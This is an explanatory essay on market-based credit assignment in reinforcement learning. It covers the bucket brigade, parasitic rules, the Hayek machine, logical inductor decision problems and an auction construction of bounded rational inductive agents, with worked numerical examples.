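# Paying agents through markets: how bidders who exploit chance distort credit for good actions

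## What is credit assignment, and why use a market for it?

Credit assignment is the problem of turning feedback about an outcome into reward or blame for the separate actions that led to it. A company's board faces it when deciding whom to promote after a good year, as does a chess program after losing a game of sixty moves, most of which were probably fine. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs learn from rewards, have proposed many solutions, including a family that uses markets. In these, agents (people, programs, or single rules inside a program) bid for the right to act, or for the reward that an action will bring, and their payments to one another distribute the reward among those who earned it.

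In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski defines the problem as one where someone carries out a task using a strategy made of interacting pieces, such as a set of rules or a group of people. They receive feedback on how well things are going, in money or some other score, and want to use it to adjust the strategy. This is difficult because the feedback is about the strategy as a whole, while any adjustment has to be made to particular pieces. Agogino, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, separates the question of which agent contributed what to a common task (structural credit) from the question of which action in a long sequence mattered (temporal credit). When agents act in turn, both questions arise together.

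Suppose a village wants a well. A surveyor marks a site, either in the valley or on the hill. A driller then drills there, deep or shallow, and a fitter installs a pump. The village pays 100 if water flows and nothing otherwise. If water flows, how much of the 100 has each of the three earned?

### Actions, states and values

An *action* is a choice open to an agent: the surveyor has two, valley and hill. A *state* is the situation in which an agent has to choose, so the driller can face two states, a marked valley site and a marked hill site. The *reward* is the village's payment, 100 or 0. Leave the costs of the work aside, and let the chances of finding water be these:

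| Site | Depth | Chance of water | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | Deep | 80% | 80 |
| Valley | Shallow | 50% | 50 |
| Hill | Deep | 30% | 30 |
| Hill | Shallow | 10% | 10 |

The *expected value* is the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities. For a deep well in the valley, it is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. The *state value* is the total reward expected from a situation onward if the best actions follow. It is 80 for a marked valley site, where the best action is to drill deep, and 30 for a marked hill site. A finished well has a state value of 100 if it has water and 0 if it is dry.

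State values depend on one another backwards, from later situations to earlier ones. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a corridor of three cells. A walker tries to step to the right; each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. Entering the last cell brings a reward of 1, nothing else brings any, and each step of delay shrinks a reward to 0.9 of its size. The value of the middle cell then satisfies

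V(middle) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(middle),

which gives about 0.976. For the first cell the equation is

V(first) = 0.8 × 0.9 × V(middle) + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(first),

which gives about 0.857. No move out of the first cell ever earns a reward. Its value comes entirely from the fact that it leads to the middle cell.

Anyone who knew such values could assign credit by subtracting the expected value before an action from the expected value after it. As Demski points out, the action was good if the expected value went up and bad if it went down. Suppose a surveyor marks the valley and the hill equally often. The village can expect 80 if she marks the valley and 30 if she marks the hill, so it can expect 55 before she chooses. Marking the valley raises that by 25 and marking the hill lowers it by 25, regardless of what drilling later reveals.

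The reward is a much worse guide. A driller who goes shallow in the valley and strikes water brings in the full 100, although the choice cut the expected value from 80 to 50. State value also changes when nobody makes a decision. As the drill goes down in the valley, the value rises from 80 to 100 or falls from 80 to 0. The gain of 20 comes four times in five and the loss of 80 once in five, so they cancel on average for an agent that takes both. But an agent that could collect the gains and leave the losses to others would make money without contributing anything.

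### Why payment by contribution is hard

In practice the village has one well and one payment, but no table of probabilities. The crudest policy gives every agent the same signal, the reward of the whole team. Agents can learn something from this, because good actions come before high rewards more often than bad actions do, but the signal is noisy. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, study teams that act in a fixed order for one shared reward. In their simulations with 16 agents, the mean squared error in each agent's credit was 30 times higher under a shared reward than under their own method, which estimates the contributions separately. A shared reward also gives credit to idle agents. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, train pairs of language models on mathematics problems, in which a Thinker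 writes out some reasoning and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. In some pairings the Solver does better on its own, yet a shared reward gives the Thinker the same credit as the Solver.

An obvious repair is to pay each agent the difference that it made. The *difference reward* of agent *i* is

D(*i*) = result of the team − result of the team without *i*.

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* uses an older name, the "wonderful life utility", for a quantity of this kind, because it resembles the change in the total result if the agent "had never existed". If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the Thinker's difference reward is 1 − 0 = 1 when the pair answers correctly but the Solver alone would fail. It is 0 when the Solver would have been right anyway, and −1 when the Thinker's reasoning changes the Solver's answer from right to wrong.

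The second term of the subtraction is hard to calculate because it describes something that did not happen. Demski contrasts this with prediction. A forecaster who gave rain a 30% chance sees whether it rained and can then score every other forecast she might have made, but an agent that acts receives feedback only for the action it chose. The village never learns what a well on the hill would have yielded, because nobody drilled there. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) states that calculating this term requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can be reset and rerun.

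Li and colleagues can meet that requirement because they can pose the same problem twice, once to the pair and once to the Solver alone. Their results are mixed. With one 7-billion-parameter model, training on difference rewards rather than shared rewards raised accuracy from 75.4% to 77.6% on a set of 500 problems but lowered it from 57.5% to 45% on a small set of contest problems. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the extra runs use more computation. The method doesn't work for the Solver, since removing it leaves no answer to score, so Li and colleagues have to reward the Solver by another rule.

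That last problem is general, because "without *i*" can mean several things. When an agent can't be removed, we replace its action with a default, and the choice of default changes the credit. Say the surveyor marks the valley and the driller goes deep. If the default is that no site exists and nobody drills, her choice was worth 80. If the default is the hill, it was worth 80 − 30 = 50. If the default is her own average behaviour, it was worth 25. This third version is the "aristocrat utility" of David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, which Deshmukh and colleagues extend to agents acting in turn. All three versions rank the valley above the hill by the same margin, since each subtracts a number that doesn't depend on which site she picked. That may be enough for training an agent, but it plainly isn't enough for dividing 100 among three people.

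Credit is also harder to assign when agents act in turn, because later agents respond to earlier ones. Suppose a driller drills deep in valleys but only shallow on hills. Marking the valley instead of the hill then raises the expected value from 10 to 80. One can attribute 50 of that 70 to the better ground, with the depth held fixed, and the other 20 to the driller's change of depth. Deshmukh and colleagues similarly separate an agent's direct effect from its effect through later agents, and they count both towards the agent's credit.

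Difference rewards also don't generally add up to the amount available. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents produce 10 together and nothing apart. Removing either one cuts the result from 10 to 0, so each has a difference reward of 10, and the village would owe 20 when it has only 10. If either agent alone could have produced the 10, both difference rewards would be zero. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, avoids this problem by averaging what an agent adds on joining the team across every order in which the team could have assembled. It gives each agent 5 in both cases. In a larger example of Garrido-Merchán's, three agents together produce 14. Their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15, while their Shapley values are about 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, which add up to 14. Shapley values require more counterfactuals, however. Calculating one exactly means comparing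 the result with and without the agent for every possible subset of the others, and the number of subsets doubles with each agent added. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026), which tests both rules on teams of language models, favours difference rewards partly because they need only one counterfactual per agent.

In *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards*, the research organisation Ought imagines someone who offers $100 to whoever improves a Wikipedia page and finds 500 edits a month later. The average edit has earned 20 cents, and evaluating a single edit could easily cost more than that. Ought's baseline solution is to evaluate a few edits at random and scale up the payments for those. If the payer checks one edit in fifty and pays fifty times its worth, an edit worth 20 cents earns $10 with probability 0.02 and otherwise nothing. The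 expected payment equals the edit's worth, but almost every contributor gets nothing.

### Letting the agents set the price

All of these schemes rely on a central payer to estimate contributions, whereas in a market the agents do the estimating. An agent that wants the next move, or the coming reward, has to pay for it, and the price serves as an estimate of the contribution of whoever made that move or reward valuable.

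Suppose the village surveyor sells the site she has marked. A driller who knows the ground expects 80 from a valley site and 30 from a hill site. These are his *break-even bids*, the highest prices a bidder can pay without expecting a loss. So the surveyor can get up to 80 for marking the valley but only 30 for the hill, and the village never has to work out what the other site would have yielded. The driller gets his money back by selling the finished well to the fitter, and the fitter collects from the village.

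Even with a market, nobody sees what the untaken action would have produced, so somebody still has to judge what a site is worth before drilling there. But a bidder who judges badly now loses money or misses good sites. A driller who pays 60 for each hill site loses an average of 30 per site and eventually runs out of money. One who bids too little for valley sites loses them to rivals. This is roughly how money acts as "a kind of distributed credit-assignment algorithm", as Demski calls it.

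In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) compare standard training methods, in which one central objective determines all the credit, to a command economy. They build a market instead. At every step, agents bid for the right to act on the current state. The winner changes the state and in effect sells the new one to the next winner. The design comes from the *bucket brigade* of the 1980s, a payment rule under which each agent that acts pays its bid to the agent that acted before it.

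A market of this type can sell two things, the right to act and the *reward contract*, which is the right to receive the reward that follows from an action. Agents can buy and sell reward contracts before the reward arrives. The holder of a contract on the valley well gets the village's 100 if water flows, without having to drill. Contracts can also guide decisions. If the best offer is 80 for a contract on a valley well and 30 for one on a hill well, the village drills in the valley and cancels the hill contract. The agent that holds a contract, or the current right to act, is its *owner*.

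A right to act is sold at every step, because its owner makes one move and then has a new state to sell. The owner of a reward contract can instead keep it until the village pays or sell it earlier, and in the meantime its value can move from 80 to 100 or to 0 by chance alone. The market therefore needs a rule for whether the owner may refuse an offer during that time.

Either good needs a rule for turning bids into a price. The highest bidder wins in both a *first-price auction* and a *second-price auction*, but pays its own bid in the first and the second-highest bid in the second, which is also called a Vickrey auction. If one driller bids 80 for the valley site and another bids 60, the surveyor receives 80 under the first rule and 60 under the second. A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if each participant does best by bidding or reporting what it believes. The second-price auction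 has this property for a bidder that knows what the item is worth to it. The first-price auction does not, because a driller who values the site at 80 gains nothing by winning with a bid of 80, and so has a reason to bid less.

But honest bids do not guarantee that the seller gets full value. Garrido-Merchán considers two bidders whose valuations are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each bids its valuation in the second-price auction and half its valuation in the first-price auction. In both auctions the seller receives 1/3 on average, while the winner's valuation averages 2/3. A surveyor facing these bidders would collect, on average, half of what her site was worth to its buyer, even before chance affected the reward that followed the sale. To judge whether a market can assign credit, we therefore need to know when the price an agent receives equals the value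 it created.

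## How do agents that buy and sell control pass reward backwards?

The oldest market of this kind consists of rules inside a computer program. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted to credit rules that act early in a long sequence and set up a success that another rule completes. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) treats each rule as a middleman that buys from its suppliers, sells to its consumers, and survives only if on average it earns at least what it pays.

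### The bucket brigade, step by step

Holland's rules, or *classifiers*, communicate by posting messages on a shared list. Each rule has a condition, which specifies the messages it responds to, and an action, which posts a new message and may also change something outside the program. It also has a *strength*, a number that is at once its wealth and an estimate of its usefulness. A single time step goes like this:

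1. The system compares the messages on the list with the condition of every rule.
2. Every rule that matches makes a bid, which is a fixed fraction of its strength. Holland suggests a small fraction such as 1/8, and scales it so that rules with more detailed conditions bid more.
3. The highest bidders become active and post their messages. Each pays its bid out of its strength, in equal shares, to the rules whose messages it responded to.
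4. If the outside world pays a reward at that step, the active rules split it equally. On the next step they also collect the bids of any rules that respond to their messages.

The algorithm does not need to record which agent acted many steps earlier, because payments pass only between agents that act consecutively. Giving extra weight to detailed conditions also lets a general rule that is often wrong survive alongside a specific rule that covers its errors. The specific rule outbids the general one in those cases and so spares it a losing purchase.

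Now let three agents A, B and C always act in that order, with a reward of 12 after C's move. Assume that each bids half its strength and that all strengths start at 0. Over one round, an agent's strength falls by its bid and rises by its revenue:

new strength = old strength − bid + revenue.

The bid is half the strength, so halving every term gives

new bid = old bid + ½ × (revenue − old bid).

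Each agent moves its bid halfway towards its last revenue. A's revenue is B's bid, B's revenue is C's bid, and C's revenue is the 12.

| Round | A's revenue | B's revenue | C's revenue | A's new bid | B's new bid | C's new bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 1.5 | 6 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 10.5 | 12 | 3.75 | 8.25 | 11.25 |

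In round one, only C earns anything. B first earns in round two, once C has something to bid, and A first earns in round three, so value moves back one step per round. After ten rounds the bids are about 11.3, 11.9 and 12.0, and all three continue to approach 12. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, proves more generally that all rules in such a chain have equal strength at equilibrium.

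In round three, A keeps 3, B keeps 6 and C keeps 3, which adds up to the reward of 12. An agent profits only while the price of what it buys lags behind the value of what it sells. As the bids approach 12, these profits shrink towards zero, because each agent pays for its position almost exactly what it will get for the next one.

This lag is a weakness because a rule that acts *n* steps before the reward receives nothing until the whole sequence has been repeated about *n* times. Holland's answer is a "bridging" rule that stays active from beginning to end. His example is a general rule for going home, which stays active while more detailed rules find the car and run the errands. It shares in the reward on arrival, and on the next repetition it pays the rule that started the plan. That first rule therefore earns credit on the second repetition, however long the journey is. But someone or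 something has to supply the bridging rule, and Grefenstette reports that earlier systems had trouble with chains of about eight steps unless their designers built in bridging rules.

### The link to temporal-difference learning

*Temporal-difference learning* is a family of methods for predicting an eventual outcome from a series of situations. Conventional methods wait for the outcome and correct each earlier prediction by comparing it with what happened. The methods that Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analyses compare each prediction with the next prediction instead. If V is the predicted reward from a state onward, the simplest update is

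new V(state) = old V(state) + *k* × (reward + V(next state) − old V(state)),

where *k* sets the size of the correction. Put bids in place of V, set *k* to one half, and this is the rule that produced the table. The next agent's bid serves as the next prediction, and C, which has no successor, learns from the reward itself. Sutton counts the bucket brigade among the early uses of the idea, and proves that the methods converge in some special cases.

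In a market, the highest bidder also chooses the next action. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025), each agent at equilibrium has an incentive to bid the state value and take the action with the highest expected total reward.

Holland's system doesn't match Sutton's method exactly, because Sutton's predictions belong to states, whereas Holland's strengths belong to rules, and one rule may fire in many states. Grefenstette sees this as an advantage, since most problems have far too many states to list. But a rule may also pay the same price for a good state as for a worthless one.

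### Parasites

A *parasite* is a rule that earns money by triggering useful rules without contributing anything. Holland anticipated the problem and argued that simple parasites go broke. Suppose C acts only if it receives a certain message and the world is in a state that B's action brings about. A parasite P posts the same message but leaves the world as it was. The world is then often in the wrong state for C, so C doesn't act and pays nothing. P loses what it paid for its own turn, and after enough losses its strength is too low to compete.

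Holland mentions but leaves aside a "more interesting case", in which the parasite is active at the same time as the useful rule. His payment rule does badly there. When C acts, half of its bid goes to P. The outside reward can be split in the same way. If P happens to be active when the 12 arrives, P and C each collect 6. C's bid then settles at 6 instead of 12, and B's and A's bids fall in turn. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, describe this as a tragedy of the commons, because any rule can profit by being active at the right moment, even if its action harms the system.

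Parasites can also do well when only one rule acts at a time, as Grefenstette shows in an experiment he likens to the end of a game of Othello. Each game starts in one of two positions. From the first, the program goes on to win 1000. From the second, it reaches a point where it must choose between two rules, one leading to a win of 300 and the other to a loss worth 0. But the rule that makes the winning move in the first kind of game also matches the position just before the loss, and it bids there too.

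After 1000 games under the bucket brigade, the rule that led to the loss had a strength of 644, while its rival, which led to the payoff of 300, had a strength of only 300. The losing rule was selling a worthless position to a buyer that could afford the price because it won elsewhere. Holland's argument does not rule out this failure, since the buyer does act and pay. If prices had belonged to states, the worthless position would have had its own value, which would have fallen to 0.

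Grefenstette compared this with a *profit-sharing plan*, which collects one bid from every rule that fired during a game and pays each the same fraction of the final reward. Under this plan, the losing rule's strength fell to 4, and the program's average reward was 628 out of a possible 650, compared with 526 under the bucket brigade. However, profit sharing requires somebody to decide where one episode ends and the next begins, and it may not suit systems in which many rules act at once.

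### Credit for single rules or for whole programs

Some researchers gave up on payments between rules. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski attributes a split in the field to the difficulty of assigning credit. *Michigan-style* systems follow Holland and give each rule its own credit, while *Pittsburgh-style* systems judge a whole set of rules by its overall performance. Demski compares the Michigan approach to an organisation that promotes and dismisses individual employees, and the Pittsburgh approach to consumers who choose between corporations.

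An early Pittsburgh-style program, Smith's LS-1, keeps a population of rule lists and tries each one on many tasks. Lists that do well get more copies in the next generation, and the program makes new lists by swapping segments between pairs of old ones. The rules don't pay one another, so parasites have no payments to collect. But LS-1 has no direct way to learn which rule made a list succeed, and it has to test a complete list over many tasks before it learns anything. Demski notes that the approach abandoned Holland's aim of learning while acting.

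Grefenstette tested both styles on a grid of 288 positions. The program makes eight moves and then receives a reward between 0 and 1000, with an average of 250 for random play. These are the average rewards at the end of learning, over five runs:

| System | What receives credit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Single rules | 468 |
| Profit sharing | Single rules | 632 |
| LS-1 style | Whole lists | 724 |
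| LS-1 style with profit sharing | Whole lists, and rules within them | 791 |
| RUDI, Grefenstette's combined system | Whole lists, and rules within them | 943 |

The bucket brigade was the weakest of the learning systems, though Grefenstette cautions that it had many settings and that nobody had much experience in tuning them. The strongest system, RUDI, also used it. RUDI chose which rule acts by profit sharing, but sorted each list of rules by bucket-brigade strength. Rules that often fire in sequence end up with similar strengths, as we would expect from the worked chain, so sorting places rules that work together near each other, and they tend to survive a swap as a group.

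### Conserving money

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 designs, known as PSALMs, kept the market but enforced conservation of money. Payments between agents only move money around, while new money comes in as outside reward and money leaves through consumption. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) points out that Holland's system creates money out of nothing, for instance when it gives a starting sum to a new rule that replaces a bankrupt one. Suppose each new rule starts with 10 and spends it on a worthless position that P is selling. The rule goes bankrupt, another replaces it with another 10, and P grows rich although the program never earns a reward.

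Schmidhuber also let the agents set their own bids, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note. In Holland's system, a rich rule bids high wherever its condition matches, because its bid is a fraction of its wealth. An agent that sets its own bid can offer 12 in one state and nothing in another, if it can tell them apart. This addresses the overpayment in the Othello example. According to Kwee and colleagues, agents in the last of the PSALMs could still take money from others and use it for something that didn't help the system.

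### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum closed that gap with property rights. His Hayek machine, introduced in 1996 and described at length in 1999, auctions the whole world to one agent at a time. Only the winner may act on the world, collect reward from it and sell it. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* finds that, under this arrangement, the market price comes to estimate the future reward from using a given agent, and a new agent can enter only if its expected utility exceeds that of its direct competitors.

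Baum and Durdanovic give the rules of a later version in full. Each agent is a small computer program. At every auction it simulates its own moves on the current state and computes a number, which can serve as its estimate of what the resulting state is worth. It bids that number or its entire wealth, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, as in the bucket brigade. The owner can keep the world by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because it pays itself. Later designs kept the basic arrangement, but Chang and colleagues moved to a second-price auction, and *Economy of Minds* replaced the small programs with prompted language models.

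Agents also enter and leave. One that has more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy its capital and afterwards takes about a tenth of the copy's profits. An agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital disappears, and whatever it has left goes back to its creator. Most of these rules answer a failure that we have already met:

| Rule | Failure it is meant to stop |
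|---|---|
| Payments only move money between agents | Agents profit from newly created money |
| One agent owns the world and collects the whole reward | Bystanders share a reward they did nothing to earn |
| The owner can outbid others and keep the world | A low bidder takes a valuable state cheaply |
| A bid cannot exceed the bidder's wealth | Agents promise money they do not have and leave debts unpaid |
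| Agents that lose their capital disappear | Overbidders go on distorting prices |
| Newcomers get their capital from successful agents | New entrants bring in money that nobody earned |
| Agents pay a small tax on each instruction they run | Programs waste computation |

The case for the design rests on accounting. Apart from the small tax, payments among agents cancel out, so any total gain must come from the outside world. Baum and Durdanovic conclude that if no other agent trades at a loss, a new agent can earn money only by increasing what the world pays. The argument assumes that agents accept only profitable trades, which is plainly false of agents that start as random code. Bankruptcy is supposed to make the assumption approximately true over time, as agents that pay too much lose their money to the others.

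Baum and Durdanovic also tried breaking the rules. Whenever money could enter the economy without being earned, which happened several times because of bugs in their code, the agents exploited the source and stopped cooperating on the task. When the tax on computation drained money too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. In other runs, they chose each auction's winner by lottery, with chances proportional to the bids, as some designers of classifier systems had recommended. If C bids 12 and a useless agent bids 1, the owner has to sell the state for 1 about one time in thirteen. Those runs never solved problems with more than six blocks. Grefenstette's systems had used the same kind of lottery, which may have contributed to their poor results.

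The blocks belong to *Blocks World*, a standard test for planning programs. This version has four stacks of coloured blocks, the first of which is a template. The program has to copy the template onto the second stack by moving one block at a time among the last three stacks, then declare that it has finished. A correct copy of *n* blocks gets a reward of *n*, and a partial copy gets nothing. In the best run, the Hayek machine solved almost 90% of problems with templates 200 blocks high, with hundreds of agents acting in sequence before any reward arrived.

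Baum and Durdanovic found that the agents divided the work. Each agent bid roughly in proportion to the number of correct blocks its moves would leave on the second stack. "Cleaners" added a constant to their bids, so they won at the start, when few blocks were right, and removed the wrong ones. About a thousand "stackers" then competed, each trying a different series of moves, and whichever placed the most correct blocks could bid the most. At the end, a "closer" won the auction and declared the copy finished.

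For comparison, a neural network trained by temporal differences managed at most eight blocks, and genetic programming, which evolves whole programs, managed about four or five. Both worked on an easier version of the task that signalled when they had finished. The gap is very large, but Baum and Durdanovic ran the rival methods themselves and gave their own agents a ready-made function that counts the correct blocks. Without that function, the Hayek machine reached about 50 blocks. The 1996 version could solve large problems only if it received rewards for partial progress.

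The system did less well on other puzzles. On Rubik's cube it got about halfway and then stopped improving. On *Rush Hour*, a game in which the player slides cars out of the way to free one of them, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles at least once across its runs, while genetic programming solved none in full. The prices from one solved puzzle illustrate the bucket brigade. The winning bids were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, and the reward was 13. The first agent paid 6.7 and sold for 7.4, and the next two also sold at a profit. The last two bids came from a single agent, which in effect paid 13.7 for a reward of 13. It lost 0.7 on this puzzle but made money on others.

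In all of these puzzles, a move always has the same result, so an agent can work out what its moves will do before it bids. The experiments therefore support the payment rules for long chains of predictable actions, but they don't show how the rules perform when chance changes the value of what an agent owns.

### Adding memory

Prices can also go wrong because a bidder can't see which state it is buying. Kwee and colleagues give the example of directions that say to turn left at the first traffic light and right at the second. The two lights look the same, so someone standing at one has to remember whether it is the first. For such cases, they added one bit of memory to the Hayek machine. Agents could read the bit along with their surroundings and change it as one of their moves.

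They tested it in a small maze where an agent sees only the four neighbouring cells. Two cells look identical, but the way to the food leads east from one and west from the other. Setting the memory bit doesn't bring an agent closer to the food, so the agent can recover its bid only by selling the state to another agent, which can now tell which way to go. After about 1000 attempts, the market had learned a working solution. The population had grown to 1000 or more but was now down to eight agents, whose bids had all converged to 100, the size of the reward. The solution used one more memory-setting agent than the task required.

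Kwee and colleagues had much less success with Blocks World. They found the Hayek machine hard to reproduce and wrote that making it stable "still seems to remain an art". When they installed five agents known to solve the problem, the system built stacks of 30 blocks. Once they let those agents create new ones, progress slowed sharply, probably because the new agents kept winning the auctions. Starting from scratch, the system typically got stuck at five blocks. Baum and Durdanovic, however, report that their results depended little on the exact settings. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version with a different programming language for the agents and simplified it by allowing each agent only one rule, so the two accounts don't flatly contradict each other.

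## How can an auction choose well when untried actions are never observed?

The agents in Blocks World could work out what a move would do before bidding on it. When agents can't do that, they can only learn what an action earns by taking it, so a market that chooses actions by price may never correct a price that is too low. Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to make decisions with a *logical inductor*, a reasoner whose beliefs are market prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

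### How a wrong price can last for ever

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes the logical inductor, a reasoner designed for uncertainty about mathematics, whose probabilities are market prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The traders are computer programs, and the prices count as rational if no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For example, the reasoner learns to price "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at about 10 cents for large *n*, if no quick method of predicting these digits exists. If the price stayed higher or lower, a trader could profit by repeatedly selling or buying such shares.

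Those bets settle whatever the reasoner does, because somebody eventually calculates the digit, but bets about actions may not settle. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that can take either 5 or 10 and whose reward is the number it takes. The agent uses a market to estimate the reward from each action, then picks the action with the higher estimate. Traders set these estimates by trading conditional contracts, each of which becomes void if the agent doesn't take the action it covers.

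Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and uses it to hold the estimate for taking 5 at 5 and the estimate for taking 10 at, say, 0. The agent takes 5. The trader's bets on 5 are accurate and its bets on 10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Better-informed traders have too little money to move the price, and they can't earn more by betting on 10 because those bets are void too. The agent goes on taking 5 forever, although the prices still meet the standard of rationality.

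This is a worst case, since Garrabrant shows only that some logical inductors behave this way. A commenter on the post notes that an agent could avoid this mistake by proving that taking 10 yields 10. But the example represents harder decisions, where no such proof is available and the agent has to generalise from experience. An agent could also occasionally try actions at random, though this risks an occasional disaster.

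Demski's contrast between forecasts and actions also applies to advice. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out in an interview with Filan (2023) that if someone tells us to exercise more and we ignore them, we never learn whether the advice was good. A market that chooses actions therefore has to follow advisers who haven't yet proved reliable, which leads to worse results when they are wrong.

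### Promises, records and tests

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) turn this into a definition of rational choice. In each round, their agent sees a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It aims for the highest reward in that round, regardless of the consequences for later ones.

The theory assigns no reward to options the agent doesn't take. One reason is a problem Oesterheld and colleagues call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The first option always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program, run on this same decision, picks the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the second option therefore gets 0, but if an agent takes the first and asks what the second "would have" given, the answer is 1.

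Such answers can seriously mislead an agent. A common standard for repeated choices is low *regret*, the gap between what the agent earned and what the best alternative would have given. Suppose an agent picks option A with probability *p*, and someone who can predict *p* sets the rewards. Option A gives 1/4 + *p*/2, and option B gives *p*/4 more than A. An agent that always picks A earns 3/4 each time but has a regret of 1/4, because B's reward is then 1. If the agent always picks B, it has no regret but earns only 1/4.

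The theory uses promised rewards instead of imagined ones. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. For example, one of ten people advising a chess novice might recommend a knight move and promise 0.6 points. The agent also estimates its own reward in each round. It is a *bounded rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, if it meets two requirements for a given set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit.

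The first requirement rules out lasting overestimation. Over *T* rounds, let

overestimation = sum of (estimate − reward).

Divided by *T*, this must end up at or below zero as *T* grows.

The second requirement is *coverage*. An agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. To test a hypothesis, the agent has to take the option that it recommends. The results add up to

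record = sum over all tests of (reward − promise).

The agent may reject a hypothesis a finite number of times for no reason. If it rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, the record, as it stands in the rounds of rejection, must fall without limit. A single test can lower the record by at most 1, so this takes infinitely many tests. The agent will therefore keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects.

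Each requirement is easy to meet alone, since an agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses, and one that always estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis, because no promise can be higher. Meeting both restricts how the agent can choose. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, for example, one hypothesis recommends the first option and promises 0.5. Following it always yields exactly 0.5, so its record is always 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least 0.5. To avoid overestimating, the agent must earn at least that much on average, which requires taking the first option in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

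Oesterheld and colleagues show that without promises, following whichever hypothesis has earned the most per test can favor the worse policy. Suppose the options in each round are numbers, and the reward is the number chosen. One policy picks the largest number. A rival picks the smallest number above 0.5, or the largest if none is above 0.5. If the agent happens to test the first policy on 0.3 and 0.4, and the rival on 0.6 and 0.9, the rival looks better because it earns 0.6 and the first policy earns only 0.4. Promises remove this bias because they can vary with the options. The first policy can promise 0.4 for the first pair and 0.9 for the second, and it would keep both promises.

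### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by constructing one from an auction. Each hypothesis has an account in a virtual currency and, in each round, bids the reward it promises or its entire wealth, whichever is less. The highest bidder wins. The agent takes the option that the winner recommends and adopts the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Unlike in the bucket brigade, no other bidder receives the payment, because no earlier action needs credit.

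Every hypothesis also receives an allowance in each round, whether it wins or not, to pay for tests. Baum and Durdanovic found that unearned money wrecked their economy, but here two conditions keep it in check. Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over time, while the total for all hypotheses, averaged over rounds, must shrink to zero. In one suitable scheme, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so each hypothesis eventually receives as much as it needs. All of them together get only about 1.64/*n* in round *n*, even if there are infinitely many.

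Suppose option A always pays 0.6 and option B always pays 0.2. An honest hypothesis recommends A and promises 0.6, while a boastful one recommends B and promises 1. Each starts with a wealth of 1 and receives an allowance of 0.3/*n* after round *n*, or 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1 after the first three rounds.

| Round | Honest bid | Boastful bid | Winner | Reward | Honest wealth afterwards | Boastful wealth afterwards |
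|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Boastful | 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Honest | 0.60 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Boastful | 0.20 | 1.55 | 0.30 |

In round one, the boastful hypothesis pays 1 for a reward of 0.2. After its allowance, it has 0.5, which is too little to outbid the honest hypothesis, so the honest hypothesis wins round two, paying 0.6 and getting 0.6 back. By round three, allowances have raised the boastful hypothesis's money to 0.65, so it wins and loses most of its money again.

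If we continue the calculation, its next wins come in rounds 11, 41 and 155. Each wait is longer than the last because the allowances keep shrinking. By round 155, the agent has overestimated its rewards by about 2.5 in total, or 0.016 per round.

The general proof works the same way. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns and no reward is negative, so wealth never falls below zero. Any money that hypotheses lose by overpromising must therefore come from their starting wealth and allowances. As the allowances per round shrink towards zero, so does the average amount by which the agent can overestimate, which satisfies the first requirement.

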